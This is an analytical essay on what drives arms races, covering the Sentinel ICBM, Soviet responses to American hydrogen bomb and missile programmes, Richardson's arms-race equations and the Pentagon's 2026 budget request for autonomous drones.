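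In 2024 the Pentagon reviewed Sentinel under the Nunn–McCurdy Act, a law that requires a review when a weapon's cost rises far above its estimate. The projected cost had risen by 81 per cent to nearly $141 billion. The review could have ended the programme, but the Pentagon certified it as essential and accepted that other defence programmes might have to shrink to pay for it. William LaPlante, the acquisition chief at the time, said that officials knew the costs but were "also aware of the risks of not modernizing our nuclear forces".

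Critics of the Sentinel missile, writing for the news site Common Dreams, blame its contractors' political influence. By their count, companies working on ICBMs spent more than $226 million on 275 lobbyists over four election cycles. Over the same period, firms involved in Sentinel gave more than $3 million to a group of senators from Montana, North Dakota, Utah and Wyoming, states with missile bases or important Sentinel work. Representative Kay Granger of Texas received $675,000 from missile contractors, more than anyone else in the House.

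These sums show how much the companies valued access to Congress, but they are poor evidence that money changed votes. The contractors gave to 92 of 100 senators and 413 of 435 representatives in 2024, so taking their money hardly distinguishes the missile's supporters from its opponents. Companies also give to politicians who already agree with them, and senators from states with missile bases would probably defend those bases without contributions. The lobbying total is also hard to interpret, because firms such as Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin sell the government many things besides ICBMs.

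Retired officers also connect aircraft makers with the military. Northrop Grumman elected General Mark Welsh, a former Air Force chief of staff, to its board six months after he retired and little more than a year after the Air Force chose the company to build the B-21 bomber. *Military's Leadership Problem*, by POGO, a group that investigates government waste, treats the timing with heavy sarcasm. The timing is suspicious, but an appointment made after the contract decision cannot show why the Air Force chose Northrop Grumman.

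Northrop Grumman has said that developing Sentinel will create 10,000 jobs, about 2,250 of them in Utah, with facilities in 32 states. The other 31 states would average 250 jobs each. The critics use this to show that the economic benefit is trivial, but it also weakens their explanation, since few senators would risk much for 250 jobs. The jobs argument is more convincing in Utah and the states with bases, where the gains are concentrated. Voters elsewhere seem to have had little attachment to the missiles. In a 2020 University of Maryland poll, 61 per cent of Americans favoured phasing them out.

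Sentinel's defenders have a strategic case that does not depend on lobbying. Russia and China are both overhauling their nuclear forces, as opponents of the American programme acknowledge. An enemy trying to disarm the United States would have to attack hundreds of separate silos, but could destroy submarines in port and bombers on the ground with far fewer weapons. Silo missiles would also be some insurance if submarines became easier to find. Wilson, Preble and Ruiz (2025), in *Gambling on Armageddon*, reply that the United States should rely mainly on submarines that can survive an attack, and that the whole nuclear programme, which they put at $1.7 trillion over thirty years, may speed up an arms race. Former Defense Secretary William Perry, like Ellsberg, objected to ICBMs because a false warning could start a war.

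Accepting the case for silo missiles does not mean accepting the case for Sentinel now, because the Air Force could keep Minuteman III in service longer. An official comparison found that this would cost nearly as much as the new missile. But the Federation of American Scientists' *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle* points out that the comparison assumed the country would deploy the same number of missiles until 2075. The Air Force does not have enough old missiles to keep 400 on duty until then and still fire some in tests. With an earlier end date or a smaller force, extending Minuteman's life would have looked much better. The Federation sees no security reason for fixing either assumption. Northrop Grumman stood to gain from both, but so did the Air Force, which would keep its missile force for another half-century whichever company built the new missile.

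## Whether the Soviet Union responded to American weapons programmes

American budget interests could have driven an arms race only if the Soviet Union armed in response to the resulting American weapons. For most of the Cold War, outsiders had to guess whether it did, because Soviet leaders kept secret why and when they made their decisions. Russian participants have since published many of the documents, which make the hydrogen bomb the easiest case to check.

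### Two hydrogen bomb programmes

Soviet physicists began thinking about a hydrogen bomb in 1945, when spies were already reporting American work on one. Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, uses official papers to reconstruct what followed. He helped design the Soviet bomb tested in 1955, so he writes with inside knowledge and some pride. A small group under Yakov Zel'dovich started on the theory in June 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of Teller's Super, and three months later the government told its weapons laboratory, KB-11, to find out whether such a bomb was possible.

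Soviet physicists soon developed a different design from two ideas of their own. In the autumn of 1948 Andrei Sakharov thought of the "Layer Cake", which alternated layers of ordinary uranium and fusion fuel around an atomic bomb. Teller had proposed something similar in 1946, but Sakharov did not know that. Vitaly Ginzburg then suggested lithium-6 deuteride as the fuel, a solid that produces tritium when neutrons strike it. By June 1949, two months before the first Soviet atomic test, KB-11 had a research plan for both the Layer Cake and a copy of the Super.

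But nobody had yet ordered the laboratory to build a hydrogen bomb. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the atomic project, had the physicists' recommendations in June 1949 but made no new decision on them until Truman's announcement of 31 January 1950. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates*, a government committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of the announcement. On 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered KB-11 to build a one-megaton Layer Cake, to test a smaller model in June 1952, and to continue work on the copy of the Super. It ordered tritium production the same day.

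| Date | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| June 1948 | | Government orders a feasibility study |
| 29 August 1949 | | First atomic bomb test |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces work on the hydrogen bomb | |
| 26 February 1950 | | Government orders a hydrogen bomb |
| Early March 1950 | Truman secretly orders an all-out effort | |
| March 1951 | Teller and Ulam report their two-stage design | |
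| 1 November 1952 | "Mike", about 10 megatons | |
| 12 August 1953 | | Layer Cake, about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | "Bravo", 15 megatons | |
| Spring 1954 | | Physicists find an equivalent two-stage design |
| 22 November 1955 | | Two-stage bomb, more than a megaton |

The Soviet order came before Truman's secret one, so Beria and Stalin were reacting to a public statement that Truman had tried to make sound routine. Chernyshev (2025), a historian of the project at the same Russian laboratory, also treats the February order as an answer to Truman, and Truman's decision as an answer to the Soviet atomic test. The dates support his account, although it is openly celebratory and weapons laboratories tend to say that the other side acted first.

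Truman's announcement probably changed only the timing of the Soviet programme. Officials could not have worked out such a detailed programme in 26 days if the physicists had not already done most of the thinking. In December 1949, before the announcement, the head of KB-11 had ordered more theorists for the hydrogen bomb group. Beria may also have had practical reasons for holding back, since he needed everyone to work on the atomic bomb until August 1949. Bundy, writing in The New York Review of Books in 1982, could find no evidence of Soviet hesitation. Beria's delay is some evidence of it, but he seems to have been setting priorities, and nothing in the record suggests that he considered giving up the weapon.

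A month after the American Mike test, Beria wrote to Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, that the Layer Cake was now of "paramount importance" and that everyone must make every effort to finish it. By then the physicists had been working on it for almost three years. The government had already postponed the test from June 1952 to March 1953, and despite Beria's letter it did not take place until August.

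Bravo had a much larger effect. The physicists had found that the Layer Cake could not grow much beyond its 1953 yield, and they had just abandoned their copy of the Super as unworkable. In January 1954 Zel'dovich and Sakharov sketched a two-stage bomb, in which gas from an atomic explosion would compress a separate mass of fusion fuel, but they doubted that it would work. After Bravo they knew that the Americans had some efficient way to build a very large bomb, and they concluded by elimination that it had two stages. Within weeks they saw that radiation from the atomic explosion could compress the fuel. Chernyshev describes a laboratory meeting on 27 March at which they were still arguing about versions of the single-stage bomb, so they probably had the idea in April.

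Fuchs's 1948 papers described compression by radiation, but Soviet theorists set the idea aside as too complicated and did not recognise its importance for six years. They learned from the Bravo test in 1954 that a solution existed, which is very useful to designers deciding what to work on. This kind of reaction does not depend on fear, and keeping the design secret did not prevent it.

The United States shows less sign of reacting to the Soviet tests of 1953 and 1955. The American Bravo test came seven months after the Soviet Layer Cake test, but Bravo's designers had begun work on it before the American Mike test of 1952. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 provoked the American decision to develop a hydrogen bomb, and after that the Americans mostly followed their own timetable.

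Fear of the Americans also does not explain why the Soviet laboratory preferred a hydrogen bomb to its other options. Early in 1950, staff at KB-11 proposed an ordinary fission bomb of several hundred kilotons, which they thought they could build fairly quickly and which would be about as powerful as the Layer Cake. In July the laboratory's scientific council refused to let it replace the hydrogen bomb. The council argued, on scientific as much as military grounds, that only a hydrogen bomb would both show that people could release the energy of light elements and lead to almost unlimited power. The state gave Sakharov and Tamm prizes of 500,000 roubles each for such work, but it could have given the same prizes for a fission bomb.

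### York's alternative worlds

If the Soviet programme reacted to the American one, American restraint might have slowed it. To examine how risky that restraint would have been, Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, imagined that Truman had taken the advice of Oppenheimer's committee in 1950. The United States would have given up the Super but kept improving its fission bombs and testing the booster. York assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored this example and gone ahead anyway.

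The Layer Cake would then have exploded in August 1953, as it did. The United States would already have had a fission bomb of about the same power, because it tested one of 500 kilotons in November 1952. American monitors would have recognised the Soviet test as partly thermonuclear, and Washington would have started a crash programme of its own. York described two ways the race could have gone from there.

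In York's "worst plausible" world, the Soviet Union tests its two-stage bomb in November 1955, as it actually did. If the Americans took as long after Truman's decision as they did in reality, their first test would come in about April 1956, five months later. York thought they would have been somewhat quicker, since by 1953 they would have had much better computers and the results of the booster test. He put the American test between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would have mattered little, because a country needs several years to go from a prototype to a large stockpile.

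In York's "most probable" world, the Soviet test comes only in 1957 or 1958, after the American one. York reasoned that without Mike the Soviet physicists would not have known that a better design existed, and would not have had Mike's fallout to study. Goncharov's documents, published two decades later, support York's view that knowing a better design existed helped the physicists, although the decisive news came from Bravo. The documents also suggest that York's worst case assumed too early a Soviet test, since it seems unlikely that the physicists would have kept to November 1955 without Bravo in March 1954. They would probably still have found a two-stage design eventually, because they had begun looking for one in 1952, before Mike.

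York's critics have often replied that Soviet work was already under way and that Stalin would never have reciprocated American restraint. Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria would have taken such restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on in either case. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, also doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated, and a notice in Amok Dispatch quotes a reference to Stalin's "malevolent and suspicious personality".

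This is a good reply to Oppenheimer, who hoped that the Soviet Union might follow an American example, but not to York, who had already assumed that Stalin would cheat or simply carry on. York argued that the United States could have been wrong about Stalin without serious harm. He also hoped for a delay long enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to deal with the weapon after Stalin's death, but he thought the chance of that was much less than even.

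York's strongest argument is the size of the American stock of fission bombs. By Chernyshev's figures, the United States had made about 950 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1949 and the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. A Soviet leader with the first few hydrogen bombs in 1956 would still have faced thousands of American atomic bombs.

York's claim that the Americans also had the advantage in production is weaker. Lithium-6 mattered for two-stage bombs as well as plutonium, and the Soviet Union began making it on an industrial scale by January 1953. The American plant at Oak Ridge reached full operation in the middle of that year, according to Goncharov (1997), in *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction*. The Americans built that plant for the programme that York's scenario removes, so if they had started from nothing in August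 1953, they might have had a working design well before they had the fuel to make many bombs. That would have extended York's few months to perhaps a year or two, still too short to overcome the American lead in fission bombs.

York therefore makes a good case that waiting was militarily safe, even if Bundy is right that no president could have survived it politically. So the Soviet programme did not force Truman to act when he did. American decisions and tests sped up the Soviet bomb, by two or three years if York is right, but they were not the reason the Soviet Union wanted one.

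### From four missiles to fifteen hundred

Budget interests probably did not change Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, so that case is an incomplete test of the budget explanation. They mattered more with ICBMs. According to Ellsberg, Congress and the Air Force kept the Minuteman force far larger than McNamara could justify. If the Soviet Union then built to match that force, budget interests helped cause a real arms race.

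The first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, was more likely a response to American bombers than to the American ICBM programme, since the Soviet Union had few aircraft that could reach America. The Soviet government ordered the R-7 in May 1954, the same month in which the US Air Force gave its Atlas ICBM top priority, and Soviet design studies had begun earlier.

The R-7 was so large partly because of a mistake about the hydrogen bomb. After the test of August 1953, Sakharov promised a more powerful single-stage bomb and estimated its weight. The government ordered the bomb on 20 November 1953 and, according to Sakharov's memoirs, ordered a missile big enough to carry it at the same time. The missile succeeded although the bomb project failed, and the missile's size helps to explain why there were only four launchers in 1961. The episode also shows that the number of American missiles had little influence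 on the early Soviet force.

The Soviet build-up came later and was very large. The Soviet Union had about 90 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, roughly 900 in 1968 and about 1,500 in 1972. The United States reached 1,054 in 1967 (1,000 Minuteman missiles and 54 larger Titans) and stopped there.

American superiority is the most obvious cause. Kennedy increased the missile programme in 1961, and in October of that year his Deputy Secretary of Defense, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States was well ahead, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. In April 1962 the Soviet government ordered the R-36, a heavy missile that the West called the SS-9. A month later Khrushchev decided to put medium-range missiles in Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States. He said in his memoirs that he mainly wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, but added that the missiles would have evened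 the balance of power. Many historians believe the second motive was important. If so, the Cuban missile crisis was partly a Soviet response to the American lead.

The Cuban missile crisis is another possible cause of the Soviet build-up. Soon after it ended, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. By then, however, the order for the R-36 was already six months old. The crisis could have prompted the UR-100, the light and fairly cheap missile that the West called the SS-11. The government ordered it in March 1963, five months after the crisis, and it came to make up most of the force. Humiliation over Cuba may thus have had more to do with how many missiles the Soviet Union built than with its decision to catch up. The change of leader in October 1964 also mattered. Khrushchev had tried to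 save money on the armed forces, and Leonid Brezhnev was much readier to give the generals what they asked for.

Matching the Americans does not explain why the build-up went on after 1969, when the two sides had about the same number of ICBM launchers. Soviet leaders may have been compensating for American bombers and submarines, or for the MIRV warheads that the United States began to deploy in 1970. Another possible explanation is that rival Soviet design bureaus had their own factories and patrons, and each needed a new missile to work on. Vladimir Chelomei, who designed the UR-100, had employed Khrushchev's son. Around 1969 his bureau and Mikhail Yangel's fought so bitterly over the next generation of missiles that Russian historians call the dispute the "little civil war". The leadership settled it by ordering both designs.

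In interviews published as *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), former Soviet officers and designers told American researchers that industry had delivered more weapons than the armed forces wanted, including some types they had not asked for. The officers had a reason to blame the industrialists for a race that had helped to ruin the country, but several of the industrialists said much the same. The evidence of industry's influence is stronger for the size and variety of the force in the 1970s than for the decision in the early 1960s to build one.

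American officials did not foresee this well. In 1965 McNamara said that the Soviet Union had accepted defeat in the race for numbers and was not trying to catch up. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), Albert Wohlstetter, formerly of RAND, compared about fifty predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers with the forces that the Soviet Union actually built. He took the predictions from the yearly statements that Secretaries of Defense had made to Congress since 1962. In most cases, even the top of the predicted range was too low. Wohlstetter added that American spending on strategic forces had been falling for years. He concluded that the United States was not racing against an exaggerated threat and that there was no spiral.

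His evidence counts against the view that the Pentagon always exaggerates the enemy's strength. But it starts just after the missile gap, so it omits the years when exaggeration was worst. The forecasts he used also came from McNamara and his successors. McNamara spent much of the decade resisting Air Force requests, so low forecasts suited him, as high ones had suited the Air Force. The Americans did not underestimate everything, either. In the mid-1960s some analysts mistook a Soviet air defence system, named after Tallinn in Estonia, for a defence against missiles, and the supposed threat helped to justify MIRV.

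Wohlstetter does refute the simplest version of action–reaction. American forecasts of Soviet launcher numbers were too low for most of the 1960s, but the United States did not increase its number of missiles when it learned the true figures. On launchers, at least, the Soviet Union seems to have reacted to the United States more than the reverse.

### Evangelista's comparison

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista offered a reason to expect this in *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988). He compared how the two states adopted new weapons, using battlefield nuclear weapons as his main case. In the United States, he argued, a new weapon usually starts at the lower levels. Scientists or officers see a technical possibility, win over colleagues and promote it to the services and Congress. They then use some outside event, often a Soviet one, to get the top leadership to approve a project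 that already has strong support.

In the Soviet Union, new weapons programmes started at the top. Secrecy and central control stifled proposals from below, though the state paid for a good deal of background research to keep its options open. When a foreign rival did something new, the leaders took notice, set priorities and mobilised people and factories, and the system could then produce a weapon in large numbers. American weapons therefore tended to originate at home, while Soviet weapons were more often responses to foreign ones. American scientists and the Army, for example, were promoting battlefield nuclear weapons by 1950, but the Soviet army took them up in earnest only after American ones had reached Europe.

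The hydrogen bomb papers give examples of stifled initiative. Ginzburg proposed lithium-6 deuteride without knowing how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, which determined how valuable it would be. Soviet spies had obtained that figure in 1945. When KB-11's chief scientist asked in March 1949 that Tamm be allowed to see it, Beria's officials objected to showing intelligence papers to "extra" people. They sent only the figures in late April, twelve days after an American journal had published similar ones. The order of November 1953 for Sakharov's bigger single-stage bomb kept theorists working on a design they soon knew to be poor, and the government did not postpone its test until July 1955.

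But the Layer Cake was Sakharov's own idea, and nobody at the top had asked for it. His colleagues at KB-11 were also working on the two-stage bomb before the government approved it. Soviet scientists could evidently start work without orders, but they could not turn an idea into a programme until Beria or his successors took an interest, and in 1950 it took a foreign event to interest Beria. Washington differed only in degree, because Teller and Strauss also needed a foreign event, which came in September 1949.

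Evangelista's comparison both supports and limits the budget explanation. If American weapons programmes begin below the level of political leaders, laboratories, the armed services and firms have many chances to promote the ones that suit them. If Soviet leaders then respond to the resulting weapons, an American interest group can unintentionally set off a Soviet programme. But the R-7 is evidence against any strict version of this pattern, because the Soviet Union flew an ICBM before the United States did.

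### Richardson's equations

People often present domestic pressure and reaction to a rival as competing explanations, although both can operate at once. Lewis Fry Richardson's model, published after his death in *Arms and Insecurity* (1960), makes it easy to see how. Let x be one state's armaments and y its rival's:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two states add to their armaments. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other, and a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own armaments restrains it. Richardson used g and h for grievances and ambitions that push a state to arm whatever its rival does. These terms can also include pressure from armed services and contractors.

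The race settles down when both rates are zero, provided that ab is larger than kl, so that cost restrains the two states more than they provoke each other. The levels are then

x = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

If kl is larger than ab, each round of arming is bigger than the last and the race runs away.

Suppose that a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 10. Both sides settle at 20. If American contractors and generals then push g up to 20, with nothing changed on the Soviet side, the United States wants 30. The Soviet Union responds by going to 25, which raises the American level to 32.5 and then the Soviet level to 26.25. The steps shrink, and the two sides end near 33 and 27. Domestic pressure initially added 10 units, but after both sides react, the total increase is about 13 for the United States and almost 7 for the Soviet Union.

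When k and l are zero, neither state reacts to the other, so the same pressure raises the first state from 10 to 20 while its rival stays at 10.

Ellsberg's account, and to some extent Evangelista's, fits a one-sided version of the model in which the Soviet Union reacts and the United States does not. If l stays at 0.5 and k is zero, doubling g from 10 to 20 moves the United States from 10 to 20 and the Soviet Union from 15 to 20. The entire Soviet increase comes from American domestic pressure, even though nobody in Moscow has a stake in American contractors. Finding out whether the real race was like this would require measuring k, l, g and h.

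### The statistical tests

Richardson tested his equations on the military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. The yearly increases lay almost exactly on the straight line that the equations predicted, but he had only four data points, and many other theories would fit them just as well.

In the 1970s political scientists began to test reaction models against bureaucratic ones. In a bureaucratic model, this year's defence spending is roughly last year's plus a little, because agencies start from what they already have. Hans Rattinger, in *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy* (1975), compared the two for the European members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, using yearly military spending from the early 1950s to the early 1970s and allowing for political tension between the blocs. Bureaucratic momentum accounted for most countries' budgets much better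 than the other alliance's spending did.

Charles Ostrom made a similar comparison for the United States in *Evaluating Alternative Foreign Policy Decision-Making Models* (1977). In his reaction model, American spending depended on Soviet spending. His organisational model followed the budget from the services' requests to the President's, then to what Congress voted and what the Pentagon spent. He estimated both models on data from the mid-1950s to the early 1970s and found that they forecast about equally well. The next year he combined them into a single model in which the outside world influenced the services' requests.

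Later studies disagreed. In *Military Spending in the United States, Soviet Union, and the People's Republic of China*, Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward (1981) found little support for the idea that the three powers reacted to one another as Richardson described, and more support for domestic politics and economics as explanations. In *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate* (1986), Ostrom and Robin Marra argued that earlier studies had used the wrong Soviet figures, because presidents and members of Congress could react only to the estimates they had at the time, which experts often revised years later. Using those original estimates, they found that American budgets did respond to Soviet spending, as well as to public opinion and the federal deficit.

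John Williams and Michael McGinnis raised a different objection in *Sophisticated Reaction in the U.S.-Soviet Arms Race* (1988). A government that foresees a rival's build-up will arm in advance. Its budget then hardly changes when the build-up arrives, so a test of whether one side's spending follows the other's finds nothing. They concluded that the American and Soviet figures were consistent with two governments anticipating each other in this way.

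### Why yearly budgets are poor evidence

Momentum in a budget is weak evidence that anyone's interests drive it, so Rattinger's results support the budget explanation less than they first appear to. Most government spending resembles last year's, including spending on roads and pensions. Momentum can also hide a large reaction to a rival. Suppose that each year a state spends nine-tenths of what it spent the year before plus one-tenth of what its rival spent. Its budget will seem to depend almost entirely on the previous year's, but if the rival doubles its spending and keeps it there, the state will eventually double its own.

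There are also only about forty yearly figures for the whole Cold War, and military spending drifted upwards in both countries for long stretches of it. Two series that drift upwards will appear related whether or not one causes the other. The delay between an action and the response varies too much to help. The Soviet government responded to Truman in less than four weeks but took most of a decade to match Minuteman. Truman's announcement and the Soviet order of February 1950 fall in the same year, so yearly data don't show which came first, and that sequence is the best evidence there is.

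The figures for Soviet defence spending are unreliable. Moscow published a single implausible number, so American analysts counted Soviet soldiers and weapons and worked out what they would cost. For comparisons in dollars, they priced Soviet conscripts at American wages, so a pay rise for American troops increased estimated Soviet spending. In 1976 the CIA changed its view of Soviet prices and roughly doubled its estimate of the share of the Soviet economy that went to defence, although the forces were no bigger than before.

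Total defence budgets also include spending that had nothing to do with the rival's missiles. American defence spending rose steeply between 1965 and 1968 because of the war in Vietnam, while the strategic part of the budget shrank. Totals can also miss an enormous build-up, because the Atomic Energy Commission paid for the warheads of the late 1950s and they did not appear in the Pentagon's budget.

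The hardest problem is that a service can seek a larger budget by overstating the enemy's strength. If Congress bought more Minuteman missiles because it believed the Air Force's inflated 1960 forecasts, a test like Ostrom and Marra's, which uses the estimates of the time, would show an American reaction to the Soviet Union, while a test using the true Soviet numbers would show none and might lead researchers to attribute the spending to bureaucratic momentum. Only someone who knew how the Air Force arrived at its forecasts could say how much of the spending came from fear and how much from the service's interest in a larger missile force.

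## The Pentagon's budget for autonomous weapons, 2023–2026

A single programme shows more clearly than a defence total who first asked for a weapon and who had to give something up to pay for it. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a little-known office that had received $225.9 million the year before. The request is still before Congress. Most of the money would go on drones, which are uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles. Some drones are autonomous, meaning that software does part of the steering or target-finding, while a person pilots the others remotely.

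### From Replicator to DAWG

The Biden administration began the effort in 2023 under the name Replicator. It wanted to field thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose in large numbers, mainly in the Pacific. The Pentagon requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*.

Deliveries fell behind schedule. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article, blames unreliable hardware and supplier bottlenecks. It also says Replicator aimed for hundreds of thousands of attack drones by 2028, far more than the thousands in other accounts. That figure probably belongs to Drone Dominance, a separate programme for small attack drones.

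DAWG absorbed Replicator in late 2025, and the Pentagon put DAWG under Special Operations Command. Officials said very little about what it did. The Pentagon requested about a hundred times Replicator's budget for DAWG after Replicator had fallen short, which resembles Livermore's growth after its first bombs fizzled. But the shortfall could also be a reason to spend more, because manufacturers will not build large factories for small orders.

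### What the money would buy

Pentagon officials described the request to reporters in broad terms. The table combines the figures they gave, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, with a separate AI figure from MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

| Item | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
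| DAWG, regular budget | $1 billion | Research and development |
| DAWG, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | Autonomy, drones and "contested logistics", meaning supply under enemy attack |
| Related weapons | $21 billion | Munitions, counter-drone equipment, and uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters |
| AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Government-owned facilities for AI |

None of these items shows how much the Pentagon would spend on AI software for weapons. DAWG was testing "orchestration tools", which coordinate many drones at once, but officials gave no price for them. The $54.6 billion is a poor measure of military AI spending because it includes airframes, boats, training and maintenance, and leaves out the $46 billion for AI infrastructure.

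DAWG's budget would have grown about 240-fold, but funding for drones would have grown much less. The Pentagon had already sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, spread across other accounts, and an official told Task & Purpose that the new request brought "all unmanned efforts" under one heading. If the categories roughly match, the money for autonomy would have grown about fourfold.

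The money would also have lasted longer than a normal year's budget, since the same official said DAWG could take two to five years to spend it. Over five years, $53.6 billion comes to about $11 billion a year, less than the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026. The request would be a huge expansion only if DAWG spent the money quickly or later budgets added to it.

Officials were vague about the weapons themselves, and nobody published a list of how many of each type the Pentagon intended to buy. Verkkouutiset's Finnish report *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran* says that Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a hearing that Drone Dominance would concentrate on the smallest attack drones and DAWG on larger ones and small uncrewed boats.

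Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, defended the use of research money by saying that drones now change within weeks, so the Pentagon should not settle on one design and buy it for years. He has a point, since a large stock of drones could be obsolete before a war began. But his colleague Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said that all the money for drones and counter-drone equipment would go into existing systems and technologies, which does not seem to be mainly research. The arrangement left Congress very little to check, whereas SAC's inflated requirements in the 1950s at least rested on target lists that the Army and Navy could dispute.

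### A request that depended on reconciliation

Only $1 billion of DAWG's money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending by a simple majority, so Republicans would not need Democratic votes. This money was part of a $350 billion reconciliation request, on top of $1.15 trillion in the regular budget. Defense One (2026) noted that Congress had never used reconciliation for defence appropriations until the previous year.

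Hurst gave three reasons for using reconciliation in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. It gave the Pentagon more freedom over when to commit the money, and it suited both one-time increases and fast-changing technology. Hurst did not mention that, because the money came from outside the regular budget, the Pentagon could also request a large sum for drones without taking money from the services' other programs, such as ships and aircraft.

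The arrangement was also risky, because Republicans might lose control of Congress in the November elections and several important Republicans already disliked the procedure. A service that badly wanted a weapon would normally try to get it into the regular budget, where next year's request starts from this year's. Officials put 98 per cent of DAWG's money outside the regular budget, so they were either very confident that Congress would approve it or less attached to the full amount than they claimed.

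### Congress's response

In June the House Appropriations Committee proposed $1 billion for DAWG and $1.4 billion for a task force on defence against drones. The $1 billion was all the Pentagon had requested for DAWG in the regular budget, the only part the committee controlled. The rest of the $54.6 billion request depended on reconciliation, and in its report the committee called that reliance "risky and uncoordinated".

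Republican appropriators in the Senate were just as doubtful. *'Not an option'* (Insinna, 2026) reported that Mitch McConnell, who led the defence subcommittee, and Susan Collins, who chaired the full committee, both thought another reconciliation bill with defence money was unlikely to pass. Collins called the administration's plan "a terrible risk".

In July, House leaders tried a smaller package with $73 billion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but defence hawks in the Senate wanted much more (Sivak and Touchberry, 2026, *Senate GOP skeptical of House's defense bill push*). By August the committees had marked up their spending bills without counting any reconciliation money. Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (2026) listed DAWG first among the programmes that would lose most, ahead of a $40.6 billion item for strengthening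 the defence industry. The article put the possible loss at the full $54.6 billion, which is slightly too high because the House bill included the $1 billion.

In November, Republicans on the Senate committee released their own draft, which moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the regular budget, including $3 billion for DAWG. Including that money, the draft gave drones and counter-drone equipment $6.2 billion. Its total of about $1.07 trillion was almost exactly what the administration had requested in the regular budget, so the added items had to displace others. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reported that shipbuilding and research lost money.

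The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues against funding the Pentagon through reconciliation. Factories need steady orders, which one-time money does not guarantee. Reconciliation money also does not continue under the stopgap bills that Congress passes when it misses its deadlines. Almost a year after Congress passed the previous reconciliation package, the Pentagon had still committed only half of the money.

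The appropriators had an interest of their own, because reconciliation lets the armed services committees write the first draft of defence spending, and the appropriators do not control money moved there. Their argument is still a good one, and it gets some support from Mike Rogers, a Republican with the opposite interest. He chaired the House Armed Services Committee, which would have helped to write a reconciliation bill. He said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", suggested about $100 billion, and favoured moving some items to the regular budget, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*.

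The elections made the full amount even less likely, because Democrats won both chambers and would take over in January. On 18 November the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, put the Pentagon's case to Republican senators at a closed lunch. Their leader, John Thune, still called it an "open question" whether they had the votes (CBS News, *Thune says it's still an "open question"*). By early December President Trump insisted that Congress could not cut his $1.5 trillion. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate defence subcommittee, said there had never been a way to pass the defence money through reconciliation and expected a final total closer to $1 trillion.

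On 3 December Congress had still not passed a defence spending bill for the fiscal year that had begun in October. Government funding was due to expire on 11 December, and negotiators were working on a stopgap that would last into late March, according to Bloomberg's *US government shutdown talks intensify*. The main dispute was over the war with Iran. Democrats wanted to bar money for offensive operations, and some Republicans were willing to accept limits in exchange for replacing used munitions. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reported that Thune was preparing to combine the stopgap with the annual defence policy bill. A stopgap normally holds spending at the previous year's level, which for DAWG was $225.9 million.

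### Who gains

DAWG is the obvious beneficiary, but it hardly seems to have been fighting for its own growth. It was a few months old when the Pentagon made the request, and had neither a large staff nor long-standing allies in Congress. In October 2026, before Congress had settled DAWG's budget, the Pentagon began merging it into a new task force within Special Operations Command, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*. The pressure for more money came from the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his staff.

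On 30 September Hegseth announced a larger project than DAWG, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The existing combatant commands direct forces in operations, while the services do most of the recruiting, training and buying. Hegseth wanted the new command to have "service-like authorities" and to "fuse procurement with operations" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). If Congress agrees, one organisation will both fight with drones and have a strong say in how many the country needs. SAC had similar influence over how many weapons it needed because it controlled its target lists.

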